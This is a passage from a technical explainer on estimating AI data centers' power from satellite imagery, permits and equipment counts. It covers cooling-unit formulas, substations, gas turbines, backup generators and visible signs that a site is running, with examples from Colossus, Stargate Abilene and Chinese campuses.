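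*Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a rule of thumb that cooling accounts for 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power uses another 40 MW, of which 8 to 16 MW goes to things other than cooling. Nearly all of that 8 to 16 MW also becomes heat, so the cooling overhead is about 1.08 to 1.16. With a peak PUE of 1.2, it is 1.04 to 1.08. An error in the overhead changes the power estimate by only a few percent, so the capacity of each cooling unit matters far more.

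Researchers in Karlsruhe have published similar formulas in full, for the different purpose of planning city heating and cooling networks. Barth, Menberg and colleagues, in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (2025), used catalog data on 527 air-cooled chillers and 634 cooling towers with fans on top:

chiller capacity in kW = 53.3 × number of fans

tower capacity in kW = 130.5 × floor area in square meters

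Analysts can estimate a chiller's capacity by counting its fans, because the heat it removes is proportional to the air that passes over its coils. For a cooling tower, they can use floor area, because a wider tower can hold more fill and pass more air.

Suppose a hall has 30 chillers with 24 fans each. By the Karlsruhe formula, each chiller removes 1.28 MW of heat, or 38.4 MW in total. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, that allows about 35 MW of IT power. A peak PUE of 1.4 then gives about 49 MW of facility power.

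Barth and colleagues tested their formulas on machines whose capacity they knew. The formulas overestimated the total capacity of 36 chillers on a research campus in Karlsruhe by 7.7% and that of 596 cooling towers in Manhattan by 23%. Estimates for individual machines were less accurate. Their errors, added up regardless of direction, came to 18.5% of total capacity for the chillers and 48% for the towers.

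Errors in opposite directions cancel when an analyst adds up many different machines. After Barth and colleagues corrected their formulas with the test data, they put the uncertainty at 51% for a typical building but only about 2% for all of Manhattan. Errors cancel much less at a data center, because its owner may have bought a hundred copies of one model. If the formula overstates that model by 20%, it overstates the whole row by 20%.

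Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in an image from September 8, 2025, and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 on August 22 and also estimated roughly 200 MW. The agreement supports the chiller count, but both teams could be wrong about the capacity of each chiller.

SpaceX's filing is a better check. Epoch AI interprets the filing's 210 MW as power for the servers alone and adds an allowance for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 MW. The estimated 200 MW of cooling would be too little for that. The owner may have added chillers before the cluster opened in October, or each chiller may remove more heat than the formula predicts. Epoch AI considers the figures consistent, which is reasonable given the formula's uncertainty.

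The Karlsruhe team also had sharper images than anyone can buy of a Chinese site. Its software counted chiller fans with a total error below 1%, but the team trained it on aerial photographs with a resolution of 7 to 30 cm, and the Manhattan images were at 9 and 15 cm. Satellite images at 30 cm are at the coarse end of the training range.

### The Omaha calculation

Epoch AI's best-documented check of its tower formula uses a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula gives 210.5 MW for all seven, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

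A permit document gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers rate cooling towers in tons. By convention, one cooling-tower ton corresponds to a flow of 3 gallons per minute and removes 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is therefore:

144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The estimate from the image is only 0.6% lower. However, the permit gives the flow of water, not the heat it carries, which also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The 3-gallon convention corresponds to a drop of 5.6°C. If the water at Omaha cools by 4°C, the same flow carries 152 MW, and if it cools by 8°C, it carries 305 MW. The match is therefore strong evidence that Epoch judged the size of the towers correctly, but weaker evidence about how much heat they remove. Epoch also tuned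 its formulas to the reference data it had, which may have made the match closer.

Some of the 212 MW may be heat from chiller compressors rather than from the data hall. The cooling-tower ton is 25% larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration because it includes this compressor heat. Barth and colleagues use the ordinary ton, 3.51 kW, with the same 3 gallons per minute per ton, so the permitted flow corresponds to 169 MW of heat from the building. The lower figure applies only if the towers serve chillers with compressors.

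A more troubling discrepancy is in Epoch AI's own database, where *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. With a cooling overhead of 1.06, the seven towers would support 199 MW, two and a half times as much. The entry does not explain the difference.

Spare towers and compressor heat could explain part of the gap. But even if two of the seven towers were spares and capacity was measured in the smaller ton, the other five would still support 114 MW of IT power. Google may have left room for denser chips, or the 79 MW figure may be too low. Epoch also had regulatory filings and information about Google's chips for this site. An analyst of a foreign site with only the towers to go on might well have reported 199 MW.

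### The unknown operating point

The same chiller or cooling tower can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how its owner runs it. A catalog gives its capacity at a particular operating point, meaning a specific set of temperatures and a specific fan speed. An outside analyst doesn't know the operating point at a given site. According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could therefore be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, so an estimate of 100 MW could mean 50 to 200 MW.

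The heat a dry cooler removes, for example, can vary by a factor of two. Heat flows from its coils to the air roughly in proportion to the difference in temperature. With fluid at 40°C and air at 30°C, the difference is 10 degrees. If the air is at 20°C instead, or the owner lets the fluid reach 50°C, the difference is 20 degrees, and the same machine removes about twice as much heat. Running the fans faster also removes more heat, because they move more air over the coils.

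Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. This is plausible, since an owner who ran every machine far below its rating would have paid for unnecessary equipment, and an owner who relied on running machines far above their rating would risk overheating on a hot day. When Epoch introduced its database, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining satellite images, hardware specifications and permit documents. For Chinese sites, however, the permits are mostly missing.

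### The Fairwater mistake

Misidentifying the type of machine can cause an even larger error. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers. The tower formula gave 1.5 GW, which is more than the IT power of the whole Colossus 2 campus and unrealistic for a building of that size.

The result was so far off because evaporation removes a lot of heat. Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10°C, so a cooling tower can remove far more heat per fan than a condenser whose fans look much the same from above.

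Epoch noticed this mistake because the estimate was absurd. At 100 kW per rack, 1.5 GW would fill 15,000 racks, and an analyst can check whether that many would fit in the building. If the same confusion had turned a true 30 MW into 90 MW, the estimate would have implied 900 racks instead of 300. Many large halls could hold either number, so the error might have gone unnoticed, particularly at a site where nobody could fly a drone or ask the builder.

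### Machines that don't show, and machines that don't run

Epoch AI's cooling formulas don't cover Amazon's standard building, which has no visible fans, so analysts have to estimate its power from other evidence, such as generators or chip purchases.

The Uptime Institute describes large fan units along the walls of a hall that can cool it without outdoor chillers, by releasing heat directly to the outside air instead of to a loop of chilled water. Uptime says cooling from the edge of the room generally works up to about 20 or 25 kW per rack, far below the 100 kW or more of a current Nvidia rack. If Amazon's buildings have a similar limit, that would help explain why Epoch expects the design to become less practical. A foreign owner with less dense racks could still use it, and a count of outdoor fans would then miss the building's power entirely.

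Analysts can also miss other cooling equipment. Barth and colleagues list machines under roofs, small units on the sides of buildings, and systems that release heat into a lake. They therefore describe their results as minimum values for installed equipment. Envision's Galaxy campus at Ulanqab has no conventional central chiller plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, so an analyst would have to count some other machine there. Owners can also bring in mobile coolers. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,390 MW of permanent cooling in early 2027, but thinks the site could support 1,500 MW of IT power with additional mobile units.

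An image taken after the chillers are installed but before the roof is finished lets an analyst estimate a building's capacity months before it opens. It might also show equipment that the roof will later hide. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes this stage at a campus that the Chinese company VNET is building in Ulanqab. In February 2025, five buildings had chillers in place, but none had a complete roof. In May 2026, another building had all its chillers and lacked only its roof, and Epoch expected it to open by the end of the year.

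Data centers commonly install one more cooling unit than they need, so that they can keep running when one breaks down or needs maintenance. Engineers call this arrangement N+1, where N is the number of units required. An analyst who assumes every unit is needed will overestimate the load by one part in N.

The size of that error depends on how the owner groups the chillers. If 120 chillers serve one shared loop with a single spare, the error is below 1%. If the owner divides them into groups of five, each with four needed and one spare, 24 of the 120 are spares and the estimate is 25% too high. The pipes connecting the chillers in each group usually run indoors or underground, so an image may not show how the chillers are grouped. Barth and colleagues conclude that determining how much of the equipment is backup requires inside knowledge of the site.

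Epoch's published formulas have no separate term for spare cooling equipment. Tuning them to real sites may have accounted for a typical number of spares, but the formulas would still overestimate the power of a site with unusually many.

### Cold air and scarce water

Many of China's new AI data centers are in Inner Mongolia, partly because of the cold. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), an EFE news agency report, gives Horinger's mean annual temperature as 6.7°C and says that this lowers the cost of cooling. Cold air affects power estimates based on cooling equipment in several ways, some raising the estimate and others lowering it.

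In cold weather, each machine can remove more heat than its catalog rating. A dry cooler removes more heat when the difference in temperature between the fluid and the air is larger. A cooling tower removes more heat when the air is cold or dry, because water evaporates faster into dry air. A data center in Inner Mongolia may therefore need fewer machines than one in Dubai to cool the same servers. A formula that ignores the climate would then underestimate the IT power of the Inner Mongolia site.

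This effect is probably smaller than an average of 6.7°C suggests, because owners have to size the equipment for the hottest hours of the year, and Inner Mongolia has warm summers as well as very cold winters. The annual mean matters more for the electricity bill than for capacity. Without the owner's design temperature, an analyst can only treat the climate as one more reason why the true figure might be higher.

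In winter, the amount of cooling equipment running is a much less reliable indicator of server load. Cold outside air can cool the water with little or no help from compressors (free cooling), and a site may need only some of its fans. The servers at Horinger could be running at full load in January even if half the fans are off.

Free cooling also changes the conversion from IT power to facility power. It lowers a site's typical PUE more than its peak PUE, because the compressors may still have to run on the hottest days. If a site does not need compressors even on those days, its peak PUE could be well below 1.4, Epoch AI's default for companies outside the largest cloud firms, and using the default would overstate facility power. Epoch adjusts the default when it has evidence about a site, and notes that air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling.

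Water is scarce in Inner Mongolia, which gives owners a reason to choose dry cooling equipment. ABC Color reports that the region has about 2% of China's water and that data centers in Ulanqab used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025. If all of that had evaporated in cooling towers, it would have removed an average of about 120 MW of heat over the year. Any cooling beyond that must have come from dry machines, outside air or water that the figure leaves out.

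Owners who switch from cooling towers to dry coolers need more fans per megawatt, so two neighboring campuses could have the same IT power but very different numbers of fans. An analyst who applied the megawatts per fan from a campus with towers to one with dry coolers would repeat the Fairwater mistake.

### Whether the formulas fit Chinese equipment

The Karlsruhe formulas come mainly from American, European and Japanese catalogs. Barth and colleagues list manufacturers such as Carrier, Trane, Daikin and Baltimore Aircoil, and no name on their list is evidently Chinese. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does not name the manufacturers of its hundreds of products.

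Manufacturers choose how fast the fans turn, how deep the coils are and how much fill a cooling tower holds, none of which is visible from above. A fan of a given size and speed moves about the same amount of air anywhere, but if Chinese manufacturers tend to make different choices from the companies in the catalogs, every estimate for a Chinese site could be off in the same direction.

The Manhattan test shows that a formula based on catalogs can be noticeably wrong even for American towers. The formula was more accurate for towers above 1 MW than for smaller ones, but it generally overestimated those above 16 MW. The Omaha towers are in that range, at about 30 MW each. Barth and colleagues could correct their formula because New York State keeps a registry of cooling towers with their capacities. A host that doesn't cooperate won't provide such a registry, and there seems to be no published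 test of these formulas on Chinese machines of known capacity.

Chinese manufacturers' documents could fill part of the gap. A Huawei design manual describes prefabricated AI data centers of 1.74 to 7.15 MW, with cooling towers and diesel generators, for racks of 50, 70 or 132 kW. If an analyst could match the modules in an image to ones in the manual, they could use Huawei's figure instead of the regression. The match would have to be convincing, though, because Huawei can also build to other designs.

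For now, the best check is to compare the cooling estimate with estimates from other equipment at the same Chinese site. Xataka reports that Epoch estimated the capacity of the four densely cooled buildings at Horinger at 286 MW, which is between the figures for the substation and the backup generators. The substation and generator figures have their own errors, but the three figures would probably not be so close if the cooling formula were wrong by a factor of two for Chinese towers.

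## Estimating power from substations and generators

Analysts can also estimate a data center's power from its electrical equipment, and the errors are mostly different from those in a count of cooling units. High-voltage lines bring electricity from the grid to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the data halls. Some sites also make their own electricity with gas turbines, and most have diesel generators for power cuts.

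A site can't draw more power than its sources can deliver together, so the combined capacity of its lines, transformers and turbines is an upper bound on facility power. The site may draw far less, or even none, because an owner can build a large substation long before using it.

| Evidence | What it indicates | Bound or plan | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | The most power the grid can send by that route | Upper bound on grid supply | The line also feeds other customers |
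| Switchyard | Where lines meet, with no change of voltage | No figure by itself | An analyst mistakes it for a substation |
| Substation transformers | The most power the site can take from the grid | Upper bound on grid supply | Spares, later phases, neighbors |
| Gas turbines | The most power the site can make itself | Upper bound on its own supply | The turbines are only for backup |
| Backup diesel generators | The load the owner wants to keep running in a power cut | Often a lower bound on planned facility power | Many of the generators are spares |
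| Permit or builder's specification | What the owner intends | Plan | The owner changes the plan |

For a transmission line, the bound depends on voltage and current. Large lines carry three-phase current, for which

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

A well-designed data center has a power factor close to 1, so a 138-kilovolt (kV) line carrying 1,000 amperes delivers about 240 MW, and a 345 kV line at the same current delivers about 600 MW. An analyst can often infer the voltage from the size of the towers and the width of the cleared strip beneath them. The safe current depends on the thickness of the wires, which a satellite image doesn't show.

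### Why substations mislead

Builders often finish a substation well before the halls it will serve. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the builder's own account of the electrical work at OpenAI's Texas campus, describes two substations. Mortenson started on the smaller one (200 MW at 138 kV) in May 2022, two years before crews cleared land for the first data halls. The larger one (1 GW at 345 kV) was fully live by March 10, 2026. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* still counted only two of the eight buildings as operating. Epoch estimated that those two needed about 294 MW, a quarter of the substations' combined nominal capacity of 1,200 MW. That combined capacity was, however, a very good guide to the campus's eventual size.

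Spare transformers also raise the capacity estimate. The 1 GW substation has five main transformers, including a spare that stays in service. If the other four can carry the full gigawatt, each handles 250 MW, and an analyst who didn't know about the spare would estimate 1.25 GW. Images from 2026 might also be confusing, because three of the five were temporary units that Mortenson planned to replace by October.

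A nearby substation may have nothing to do with the data center. The Federation of American Scientists gives this as a general warning, and its images of Khazna's Ajman site show a utility's power station just to the northwest. A substation could have misled analysts in a similar way at the Memphis site that became Colossus 2. According to MLGW (2025), the city's electricity, gas and water utility, a "very large" substation stood just west of the site in May 2025, when the site was using little electricity and xAI had not yet made a final request for more.

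A campus with no visible substation may still get its power from generators off site. In an August 2025 image of Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis found over a hundred chillers but no substation or turbines. The turbines were across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, so an image cropped to the campus would have missed the whole power supply. Cleanview reports that medium-voltage lines carry the turbines' power to the data halls.

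Builders in China often put substations indoors, so an analyst may not be able to count the transformers. The power estimate then has to rely on the incoming lines, the size of the substation building and any published rating.

### The three substations at Colossus

An October 2025 satellite image of xAI's first Colossus site shows a third substation besides the old 8 MW one and the newer 150 MW one that the utility had marked. The third is roughly as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW. The comparison is reasonable because the two were built for the same customer, on the same grid and only about a year apart.

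MLGW confirmed the figure in a statement on May 5, 2025, saying that xAI had requested a second 150 MW and that a substation to supply it was under construction. The utility published the number five months before the satellite took the image, so this was not a blind test of the method.

The statement also gives the power supplied to xAI, which may differ from what the equipment can handle. The new substation supplied 142 MW and the old one 8 MW, which add up to the 150 MW in xAI's first request. The new substation could probably deliver 150 MW, but xAI needed only 142 MW from it to reach the agreed total. The Federation instead treats the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign of how inexact image-based estimates are.

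The old substation is a better example of what images can miss, because a sixfold increase in its capacity might have been almost invisible from orbit. An earlier fact sheet from MLGW says that several new circuit breakers would raise its capacity to 50 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* puts the cost of that upgrade at $760,000, compared with $24 million for the new 150 MW substation.

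A finished substation may also go unused for months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* says the third substation looked complete on September 17, 2025, but didn't appear to be connected to the building. An image from February 11, 2026 shows red cables joining the two. That same day, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies Memphis with electricity, authorized up to 150 MW more firm power for xAI, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Epoch had assumed the substation was in use from November, so its timeline may have been three months early.

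Even with all three substations, the grid provides only about 300 MW. Epoch estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW, and Anthropic, which rents the computers, reported more than 300 MW. If Anthropic meant IT power, as Epoch presumes, the site also needs turbines to run at full load, because cooling uses electricity too. An analyst who treated the substations' capacity as the limit for the whole site would have underestimated the site's power.

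### Counting turbines

Gas turbines are large enough to count from above. The Federation of American Scientists identifies them by their cylindrical exhaust stacks, square air filters, and arrangement in rows that face the same way.

The 35 turbines photographed at Colossus from a chartered plane had a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The group published the photographs on April 9, 2025. xAI had applied in January for a permit for 15 turbines. The Federation's study describes those 15 as already permitted by then, but the county approved them only on July 2, according to the timeline in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

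The law center was campaigning against the turbines, but its opponents did not dispute its count of 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. Two weeks after the first photographs came out, the law center flew over again with a thermal camera and found more than 30 running.

The count also gave a sensible upper bound on power. The first new substation wasn't yet supplying the site when the plane took the photographs, so the turbines and the old substation together could provide 430 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power was 278 MW at that time. With a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power would have been 389 MW, about 10% below the available supply.

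Estimating capacity from a turbine count requires knowing the turbines' type, because output varies widely between models. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization that later sued xAI over the turbines, reported that new satellite images showed three larger turbines at Colossus, while xAI had removed some smaller ones. The number of turbines could therefore fall while total capacity rose. The 35 turbines in Memphis averaged 12 MW each. At Abilene, Epoch AI counted ten turbines, finished or under construction. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* uses permit documents to put the plant's initial capacity at 360 MW, or 36 MW per turbine. An analyst who applied the Memphis average to Abilene would have estimated 120 MW, a third of the permitted figure.

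Many owners install turbines to start work before the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup. Cleanview expects this at Abilene, and Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced the same plan for Colossus. Once turbines are backup, adding their capacity to substation capacity counts much of the load twice. The two Abilene substations and the 360 MW of turbines total 1,560 MW, about a third more than the 1,176 MW that Epoch's estimate implies for all eight buildings.

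### Backup generators smaller than the load

Many owners size their backup diesel generators to carry a data center's full load, so the generators' total capacity can give a simple estimate of that load. Spare generators make this estimate too high, and leaving part of the load without backup makes it too low.

Suppose an image shows 50 generators that can each supply 3 MW, for a total of 150 MW. If a fifth of them are spares, the site's full load is 120 MW. If the owner has backup for only half the site, the load could be 300 MW. The generators would look the same in both cases. Without an air permit, the analyst also has to guess whether each generator supplies 2 MW or 3 MW.

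Owners of AI data centers have reasons to buy fewer diesel generators than a bank or a hospital would. Cleanview notes that training a model doesn't need power as reliable as answering users' requests does. At Colossus, xAI has 150 MW of batteries to help it through outages and has agreed with its utility to cut consumption when demand on the grid is high. The batteries don't add to the site's supply, since they only store electricity from other sources. For the largest AI sites, generator capacity is therefore safer as a lower bound on planned facility power than as an estimate of it, provided few of the generators are spares.

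### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power for one building at Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW. They drew on direct reports of power capacity and on Epoch AI's own models of cooling equipment and AI chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range. For the whole campus, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, a difference of about 400 MW, or the power of nearly three buildings.

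How much the agreement between six values is worth depends on whether their errors are independent. If each has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √((1 + 5*r*) ÷ 6)

If *s* is 20%, the average of the six sources has an error of about 8% when their errors are uncorrelated and about 15% when the correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, the other five sources only reduce the error from 20% to about 15%.

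Some of the evidence for Abilene's capacity probably comes from the same source. Crusoe, the campus's developer, announced 1.2 GW for eight buildings, or 150 MW each (Crusoe, 2025). The two substations also add up to 1.2 GW, presumably because engineers sized them for that plan. Crusoe's impact report for 2024 gave both the power capacity and the number of chips, so a direct figure and a chip-based estimate could come from the same document. Cleanview found that Crusoe's turbine orders total nearly 1.2 GW and inferred from the match that most of the turbines were meant for Abilene. Because that inference relies on the announced total, the orders can't also confirm the total.

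A later statement by Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, has the same weakness. In September 2026 an executive said that six buildings totaling 618 MW had been delivered, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI points out that this matches the IT power per building Crusoe reported earlier. Oracle may have measured the 618 MW, or it may have multiplied Crusoe's design figure by six. The statement is better evidence that the six buildings were ready than that each one can use 103 MW.

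The cooling estimate is more independent because it starts from what crews installed, but they installed it to the same plan. If the owner later bought fewer chips, estimates from the substations, cooling equipment and announcements could all match and still overstate the load. In a mild case recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch moved the next stage at Abilene from April 1 to late May after an Oracle post in April 2026 implied that only 200 MW was operating there.

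Some of the evidence also conflicts. Epoch writes that the smaller, 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but by its own figures they need 294 MW, including 206 MW for their computers. The gap could be due to a third bay that Mortenson added in 2024, which may have raised the substation's capacity, or to the five gas turbines that were in place by the time the first building opened.

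For a similar campus in China, an analyst would most likely have neither an air permit with blueprints nor a contractor's public description of the substations. The developer might still announce the total power. The analyst could make a chip-based estimate only if somebody disclosed the number of chips, so the cooling equipment would be the only dependable source.

### The Urals power grid, 1958–59

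The CIA faced a similar problem when it wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich. A plant's output of enriched uranium is proportional to the electricity it uses, but Soviet censors kept the Urals power network secret. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), which the CIA released in 1994, describes how Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves worked out the power supply to three atomic sites.

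Reeves had controlled the flow of power around Boston for an electricity company. In 1958 he came across a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk control room, with a diagram of the regional grid on the wall. The censor had covered the names and meters but left the pattern of lines visible. Reeves recognized one power station because its connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Starting there, he identified other stations by following lines that the Soviet press had described. He counted five symbols that he took for generators at one station and eight at another, the same numbers that a British delegation had seen in 1957.

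The press had reported two lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the diagram showed only one arriving from the north. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. Photographs from a reconnaissance balloon showed that the line bypassed the main industrial city on the way, so the power station existed to supply the enrichment plant and another atomic site.

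In April 1959, Reeves estimated the power supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and analysts concluded from the images that his estimate was about 10% too high. He had based it on power lines and power stations because he thought the dots nearest the lines on the substation symbols were switches, not transformers. The U-2 images confirmed this, so an estimate that treated the dots as transformers would have been meaningless.

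The check relied on interpreting photographs rather than reading a meter, and clouds hid the plutonium site at Kyshtym, where Reeves had estimated 150 MW. Lowenhaupt also took part in the work and plainly admired the result. But Reeves had stated his margin of error before the flight, and the later figure fell within it. He used at least 103 Soviet publications, reports from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. He was also lucky that one power station served almost nobody except the sites he was studying. An AI campus on a large public grid shares its power stations with millions of other customers, so an analyst would need to know how much power they all use to estimate the campus's share by subtraction.

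## Telling whether a site is running

Cooling units, transformers and turbines show how much power a data center could use, but a finished building may stand empty for months after this equipment is installed. To judge whether servers are running, analysts look for signs such as spinning fans, water vapor, parked cars and heat.

It is easy to tell that a site isn't running when none of its buildings is finished, but buildings that look finished are harder to judge. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts that campus at 0 MW in June 2026 because no building had a complete roof or any sign of active cooling.

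### Turning fans

A color satellite image combines separate recordings in red, green and blue light, which many satellites make a fraction of a second apart. A stationary object falls on the same pixels in all three recordings and keeps its normal color, but a moving fan blade falls in a different place in each, which leaves patches of false color over the fan. Epoch AI calls these patches colored motion artifacts.

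Suppose a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across turns twice a second, and the satellite records red a tenth of a second after blue. The fan makes a fifth of a turn in that time, so the tip of each blade moves about 3.5 meters, or seven pixels at 50 cm resolution, which an analyst should be able to see. But if the fan has five blades, each blade moves to where the next one was, and the colors line up as if the fan were still. This is unlikely to hide a whole row of fans unless they all turn at the same speed.

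Artifacts in an image prove that a fan was turning when the satellite passed, but crews also run the fans during tests, so the hall may not have been full of working servers. Stationary fans are even weaker evidence of whether a site is running, because a busy site may not need all its fans in cold weather.

Epoch AI therefore combines the artifacts with other evidence. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes artifacts on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as "strong evidence" that two buildings are running, and counts 133 MW of IT power for them. *Meta Huntsville* reports artifacts on only a few fans on one building and construction equipment still on site, so it keeps its estimate of running IT power at 0 MW.

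Both decisions are reasonable, but they give a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. A few moving fans at Huntsville might mean that some servers were already on. At Eagle Mountain, the 133 MW is what the buildings are equipped to support, and the moving fans can't show how much of it the servers were using. Epoch AI gives no minimum number of moving fans in its methodology. At Horinger, artifacts on "some" of the fans were enough when the building also looked finished.

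### Vapor, cars and cranes

Air leaves a cooling tower warm and moist, and if the outside air is cold enough, some of the moisture condenses into a visible plume. A plume therefore shows that the tower was cooling water that something had heated. The size of the plume is a poor guide to the amount of heat because it also depends on the weather. A tower may produce a thick plume under a light load on a freezing morning and none under a full load on a dry summer afternoon.

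The absence of a plume is stronger evidence of a low load when another tower nearby has one. In an image of Horinger from March 5, 2026, Epoch AI saw vapor above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. The plumes at Building 1 support this conclusion because they show that the weather that day allowed vapor to condense, but Building 4 could still have been running a small load.

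Parked cars are weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists thinks vehicles alone show only that staff are probably on site, so it does not consider them a significant sign of activity. The type of vehicle and its position help somewhat. In an image of Stargate Abilene from September 26, 2025, Epoch AI noted many neatly parked cars beside Building 1, and trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2.

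Even with these clues, Epoch AI drew two different conclusions from the same image. When it introduced its database in November 2025, it described both buildings as "likely fully operational" on the date of the image. Its directory now lists Building 2 as fully operational from December 24, almost three months after the image. The new date comes from a Texas construction filing, and Epoch considers it consistent with an image from January.

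Cars may have been a better guide at Abilene in March 2026. On March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from outside but had fewer cars beside them than Buildings 1 and 2. This fits Oracle's April 22 post, which implied that only the first two buildings were running. The evidence would be more convincing if Epoch had published a prediction based on the cars before the post appeared.

When construction equipment leaves, the heavy outdoor work is over, but installing and testing servers can take months more. Equipment can also remain at a site that is already running. At xAI's first Colossus site, the Federation's study found what looked like a construction storage area next to a building in operation.

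| Sign | What it shows | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Colored artifacts on fans | The fans were turning at that moment | Cold weather may have made the fans unnecessary, or they may be too small to see |
| Vapor over cooling towers | Warm water was running through the towers | The air may have been too warm or too dry for a plume |
| Cars by the entrance | People were probably on site | A running data center needs few staff, and they may park elsewhere |
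| No cranes or trucks | Heavy outdoor work is over | If cranes and trucks remain, part of the site may still be running |

### What a thermal camera measures

All these signs are indirect, and so is thermal infrared imagery. The cameras measure infrared light, and it takes several steps to get from that light to an estimate of the heat a site releases.

Every surface gives off infrared light, and a warm surface gives off more than a cool one. The camera records radiance, which is the power of the light arriving from a patch of ground, in a given direction and range of wavelengths. For Landsat, a series of American satellites with free images, analysts convert radiance into temperature with the formula

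T = K₂ ÷ ln(K₁ ÷ L + 1)

where L is the radiance and K₁ and K₂ are constants for the camera's thermal band. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026), which describes software for this task, takes the constants from a file that comes with each image. The result, T, is the brightness temperature in kelvins. It is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off that much light.

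A real surface gives off only a fraction of the light that a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. This fraction is its emissivity. If an analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 and the true value is 0.90, the calculated temperature is up to about 4°C too low. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity, so a hot metal casing can look cold. Water vapor in the air also absorbs some of the light on its way up.

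Correcting for both effects takes more data. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) combines four satellite and weather datasets to get surface temperatures for one English city. *HeatMat* (2026) simulates how building materials warm a city. Its heat map of a Detroit district had a pattern similar to a Landsat image from the same time, but different absolute temperatures, which the paper suggests may be because the Landsat image was uncorrected.

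### Two hundred megawatts on ten hectares

Even an exact surface temperature is not a measurement of heat output. Consider a site that releases 200 MW of heat over 10 hectares, or 100,000 square meters:

200,000,000 W ÷ 100,000 m² = 2,000 W per square meter

Strong midday sunlight delivers about 1,000 W per square meter. A pale roof that reflects 70% of it absorbs about 300 W per square meter. The site releases almost seven times as much heat as its roofs absorb, so one might expect it to stand out in any thermal image.

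A running data center may not look hot to a thermal camera, because fans carry most of the heat away in warm air instead of it passing through the surfaces the camera sees. Warm air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use. Masley, a blogger who has worked through the physics of data center heat, writes that an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 to 15 W per square meter for each degree it warms. If all 2,000 W per square meter left through the surfaces, they would be 130 to 200°C hotter than normal, which is hotter than any data center looks.

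Suppose instead that 2% of the heat, or 40 W per square meter, warms the outer surfaces. By Masley's figures, that makes them about 3 to 4°C warmer. The 300 W of absorbed sunlight makes them 20 to 30°C warmer. If dust cuts the roof's reflectivity from 70% to 65%, the roof absorbs another 50 W, which is more than the 40 W from the servers.

Thermal images taken at night remove the effect of direct sunlight and leave the 3 to 4°C of warming from the data center itself. Concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset, so the best time to take an image is shortly before dawn. A data center that trains models around the clock will still be running and giving off heat then, while many nearby buildings will have cooled down.

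Wind remains a problem at night. If a stronger breeze doubles the heat loss per degree from 10 to 20 W, the same 40 W warms the surface by 2°C instead of 4°C. An analyst who doesn't know the wind speed can't tell a site using 200 MW in a breeze from one using 100 MW in still air.

The cooling machines are much warmer than the roof, at least if they are dry. But their temperature also depends on fan speed, because faster fans remove the same heat at a lower coil temperature.

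Evaporative cooling makes a site's heat harder to detect in thermal images. On a dry afternoon at 35°C, the wet surfaces in a cooling tower may be below 30°C, so the tower could be removing 30 MW of heat and still look colder than a sunlit roof beside it. Huawei uses cooling towers at Horinger, so a method that worked on the air-cooled chillers at Abilene could fail there.

### Landsat and HotSat-2

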